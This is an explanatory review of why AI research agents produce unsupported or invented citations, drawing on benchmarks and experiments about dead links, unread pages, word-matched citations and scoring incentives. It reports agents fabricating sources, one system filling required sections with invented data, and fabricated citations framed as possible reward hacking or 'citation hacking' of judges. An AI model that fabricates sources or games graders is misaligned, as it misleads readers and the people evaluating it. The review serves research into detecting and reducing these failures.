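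DeepHalluBench gives less support to the idea that early errors spread. In the five agents that displayed their plans, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination. Zhan and colleagues still name the spread of errors as a main cause of failure, noting that in Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that set off others came in the first third of the process. But that percentage covers only errors that did spread, so it doesn't show that spreading is common. The low rates don't rule that out either, because they cover only planned actions, not false claims that an agent copies from its notes into the report.

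### Links written from memory

A language model writes a web address one piece at a time, like any other text. Unless the product makes the model copy addresses from a list, it can produce one that looks right but isn't. Many websites build addresses from predictable parts, such as a date and the words of a headline, so a model trained on many of them can write a convincing address for an article that doesn't exist.

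The main evidence comes from dead links. If an agent copies addresses from a search index that is slightly out of date, many of its dead links should lead to pages that once existed. In their audit, Rao and colleagues found Wayback Machine copies for 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, but only 28% of those from Google's. They suggest that an agent that searches in many steps may blend the addresses of pages it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it visited. They couldn't see inside either product to check these explanations.

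Agents don't seem to follow many invented addresses while they browse. Yu and colleagues examined about 19,600 steps by an agent running the open model MiroThinker-30B on four sets of search tasks, and it tried to open a nonexistent page only 42 times. Agents may therefore invent most links while writing their reports, by which time the original address may be far back in the context or missing from a summary. This is a guess based on one model, which is not among the products known to invent many links.

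A model can also add content from its training to a cited sentence. In the food safety example from AI-Q, the cited page discussed some of the points missing from the notes. The orchestrator's model had probably learned those points in training. A reader who opened the page would find partial support for the sentence, even though it was a hallucination relative to the orchestrator's input.

Developers can test for invented links by comparing a report's links with the log of pages the agent retrieved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* does this and discards any link that isn't in the log before scoring the report. Its error rates therefore measure unsupported claims and missing citations, and give little information about invented sources.

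The same log can be used to prevent fabricated links. If the model writes only a source number and ordinary software fills in the address from the log, the report can't link to a page the agent never retrieved. The model can still choose the wrong number, and numbering can fail in other ways. For example, MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the agent's internal notes instead of web pages, which readers can't open.

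### Citations attached after the answer

Some systems search for supporting pages only after writing the answer. Wallat and colleagues expected better citations from systems that generate the answer and citations together. They tested one built on Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents and cite them. With its standard prompt, the model chooses which documents to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations.

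The questions came from real users, and the model received five Wikipedia passages for each. The team took short phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", then added each phrase to the end of another document and asked the question again. The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases, and the table shows how often it then cited the altered document.

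| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model seems to have chosen many citations by matching words, which can easily produce citations that don't support the claim. A stray mention of "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage, for example, is not evidence that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin. In one version of the paper's example about Germany's capital, the model cites a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

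The team planted the matching phrases, so the 57% doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are wrong. It also doesn't prove that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken the answer from the right passage and then chosen the citation by superficial word matching. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the added text might change how the model reaches its answer, and they tested only a compressed version of one model.

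The misattributed claims in DeepHalluBench fit this explanation and loss between steps equally well, since the agent had a supporting page but cited a different one. Neither explanation accounts for invented links, because a search for supporting pages returns pages that exist.

### Pages the agent never read

An agent can cite a page it couldn't open or knew only from a search result. In the MiroThinker runs, websites blocked automated access in 1,127 steps, about 6% of the total, and in another 87 the agent reached video or other content it couldn't read. Many steps were searches, so the failure rate among attempts to open a page must be higher.

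Agents may also not open pages even when they can. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 had a tool for opening pages but never used it in 18 runs, and wrote its cited reports entirely from search results. The one built on GPT-5.6 Terra opened official documents and searched within them. The study didn't check whether the citations supported the claims, so it shows only that an agent can write a cited report without opening its sources.

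In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write briefs on 63 research questions after seeing only the first part of each source. In one version, the model received papers found by a search. In the other, it received the papers cited in a real study on the question.

| Characters shown per source | Cited claims supported, search results | Cited claims supported, authors' sources |
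|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

The gains from 400 to 1,500 characters are far too consistent across questions to be chance, and a second detector confirmed them. The first 400 extra characters produced most of the gains. With 1,500 characters, the choice of sources did not affect how often they supported the claims.

This is a controlled experiment, so it gives better evidence of cause than a count of errors in finished reports. But it tested one small model on a fixed collection of papers, and 42% of cited claims lacked support even at the highest setting. Chaganti also cites an earlier study in which full documents led to worse citations than short extracts.

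In the PricewaterhouseCoopers experiment, citations got worse as agents made more searches and page visits. Those agents collected more sources, whereas Chaganti showed the model more of each source. An agent could well improve when it sees more of each source and get worse when it collects more sources, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Agents may not use the pages they open. In DeepHalluBench, agents drew on far fewer passages from late searches than from early ones, even when the later results were more relevant to the question. Zhan and colleagues compare this to anchoring, the human tendency to rely on the first information received. An agent that had already found what it needed would show the same pattern, so the drop isn't always a fault.

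An agent that finds too little information still has to complete its report. Yu and colleagues ran two research systems on 100 tasks each and used GPT-5 to check the reports for claims that the retrieved evidence didn't support. GPT-5 found such claims in 25 of the reports from Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and in 80 of those from Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. They attribute the difference to Step Deep Research filling required sections with invented data. The true gap may be smaller, because GPT-5 may have been more lenient when judging its own reports.

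None of these studies deliberately blocks pages to see what the agent cites instead. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether failed page visits cause bad citations.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train and select models by their scores, so a faulty scoring rule can encourage hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students who guess on a hard exam. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

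A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any answer that might be right is worth giving. A 1-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a 3-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, and think this would do more good than adding more hallucination tests.

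The problem is worse if a grader counts citations without opening them, because a citation then earns credit even if it is certainly false. Suppose a grader gives 1 point per citation, opens a share k of the links, and deducts c points for each false one it finds. An invented citation earns (1 − k) − kc on average, which is above zero when

k < 1 / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a caught fabrication is 1 point, invented citations raise the score unless the grader opens at least half the links, but if the penalty is 9 points, opening a tenth of them is enough to remove the gain. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so these incentives can shape a model's behavior even if the model never calculates them.

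DeepHalluBench includes 25 unanswerable questions that test whether agents guess or decline. Google's agent correctly rejected none of them, xAI's rejected 2, OpenAI's 7 and Perplexity's 8. The agents from Qwen and Salesforce rejected 18 and 20, but neither correctly answered any of the 25 answerable questions of the same kind. These results fit the argument that scoring encourages guessing, but they don't show that scoring caused the behaviour.

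*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests the argument more directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. The study uses 12 versions of three open models, saved at successive stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests, first by having it imitate example answers and later by reinforcing answers that score well.

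The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine without any search tool. A third of the questions were about things that don't exist, so they had no correct source. Asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the increase. In the three base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to below 1%, largely because these models seldom cite anything. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved like the post-trained ones.

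Naboulsi also trained a simple program to choose between two answers based on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible, without checking whether the sources existed. The program chose the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, but it showed almost no preference when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader like this would therefore reward a model for citing more, largely regardless of how convincing the citations looked.

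The study doesn't show that rewards caused the fabrication, as Naboulsi says. Most of the increase appeared by the end of the imitation stage, before the stages that use rewards. Models may have learned from the examples that a good answer has references. They may also have produced more when asked because they were following instructions. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most for real but obscure sources, where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, but it didn't. The rates are also rough, because in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the citations that the automated judge labeled fabricated were not.

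Some researchers now train search agents with citation rewards. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer fails to penalize shortcuts and hallucinations along the way, and adds rewards for facts that the cited sources support and for connecting the evidence. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) assigns a separate reward to declining to answer. An LLM judge also scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. An agent could get full marks by citing everything it had retrieved, which the paper calls "citation hacking", so the judge also penalizes irrelevant citations.

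*ATTRICITE* (2026) doesn't need a judge. It trains Qwen3-4B to find the paper that an author cited in a given passage, with a reward that depends only on whether the final choice matches. The model can choose only papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent one. But other papers may also support the passage, and the reward treats choosing them as wrong.

When an LLM judge sets the reward, training also rewards any unsupported claim the judge misses, and judges miss many. These experiments show that researchers take bad incentives seriously, but not how companies trained the commercial agents that invent links, since companies rarely publish their reward rules.

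### Which causes have the best evidence

Among the explanations for invented sources, writing from memory has the strongest support. The pattern of dead links points to it, because an agent that only copied addresses from its log would probably not invent so many. Incentives have the next strongest support. Naboulsi's experiment shows that asking for citations can produce false ones on a large scale, but the models had no search tool and the study never changed a reward. A model could also fall back on memory when it loses information between steps or leaves pages unread, though none of the studies above measures how often this produces an invented link. Attaching citations afterwards is the least likely cause, unless the model also writes the addresses itself.

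The causes rank differently when the source is real but doesn't support the claim. Loss between steps has the most evidence from complete agents, because two teams using different methods found many claims that had lost their proper citation. Reading too little of each source comes second. Chaganti's experiment is better designed to show cause, but it used one small model in a simple system. Citing by word match is third, since the evidence comes from planted phrases and a single model from 2024. TrajectoryKit's false statistics suggest that models also fill gaps from memory and attach a real link, but careless reading could also explain them. Incentives have the weakest evidence, because Naboulsi's judge recorded no cases of a real work cited for a claim it doesn't support.
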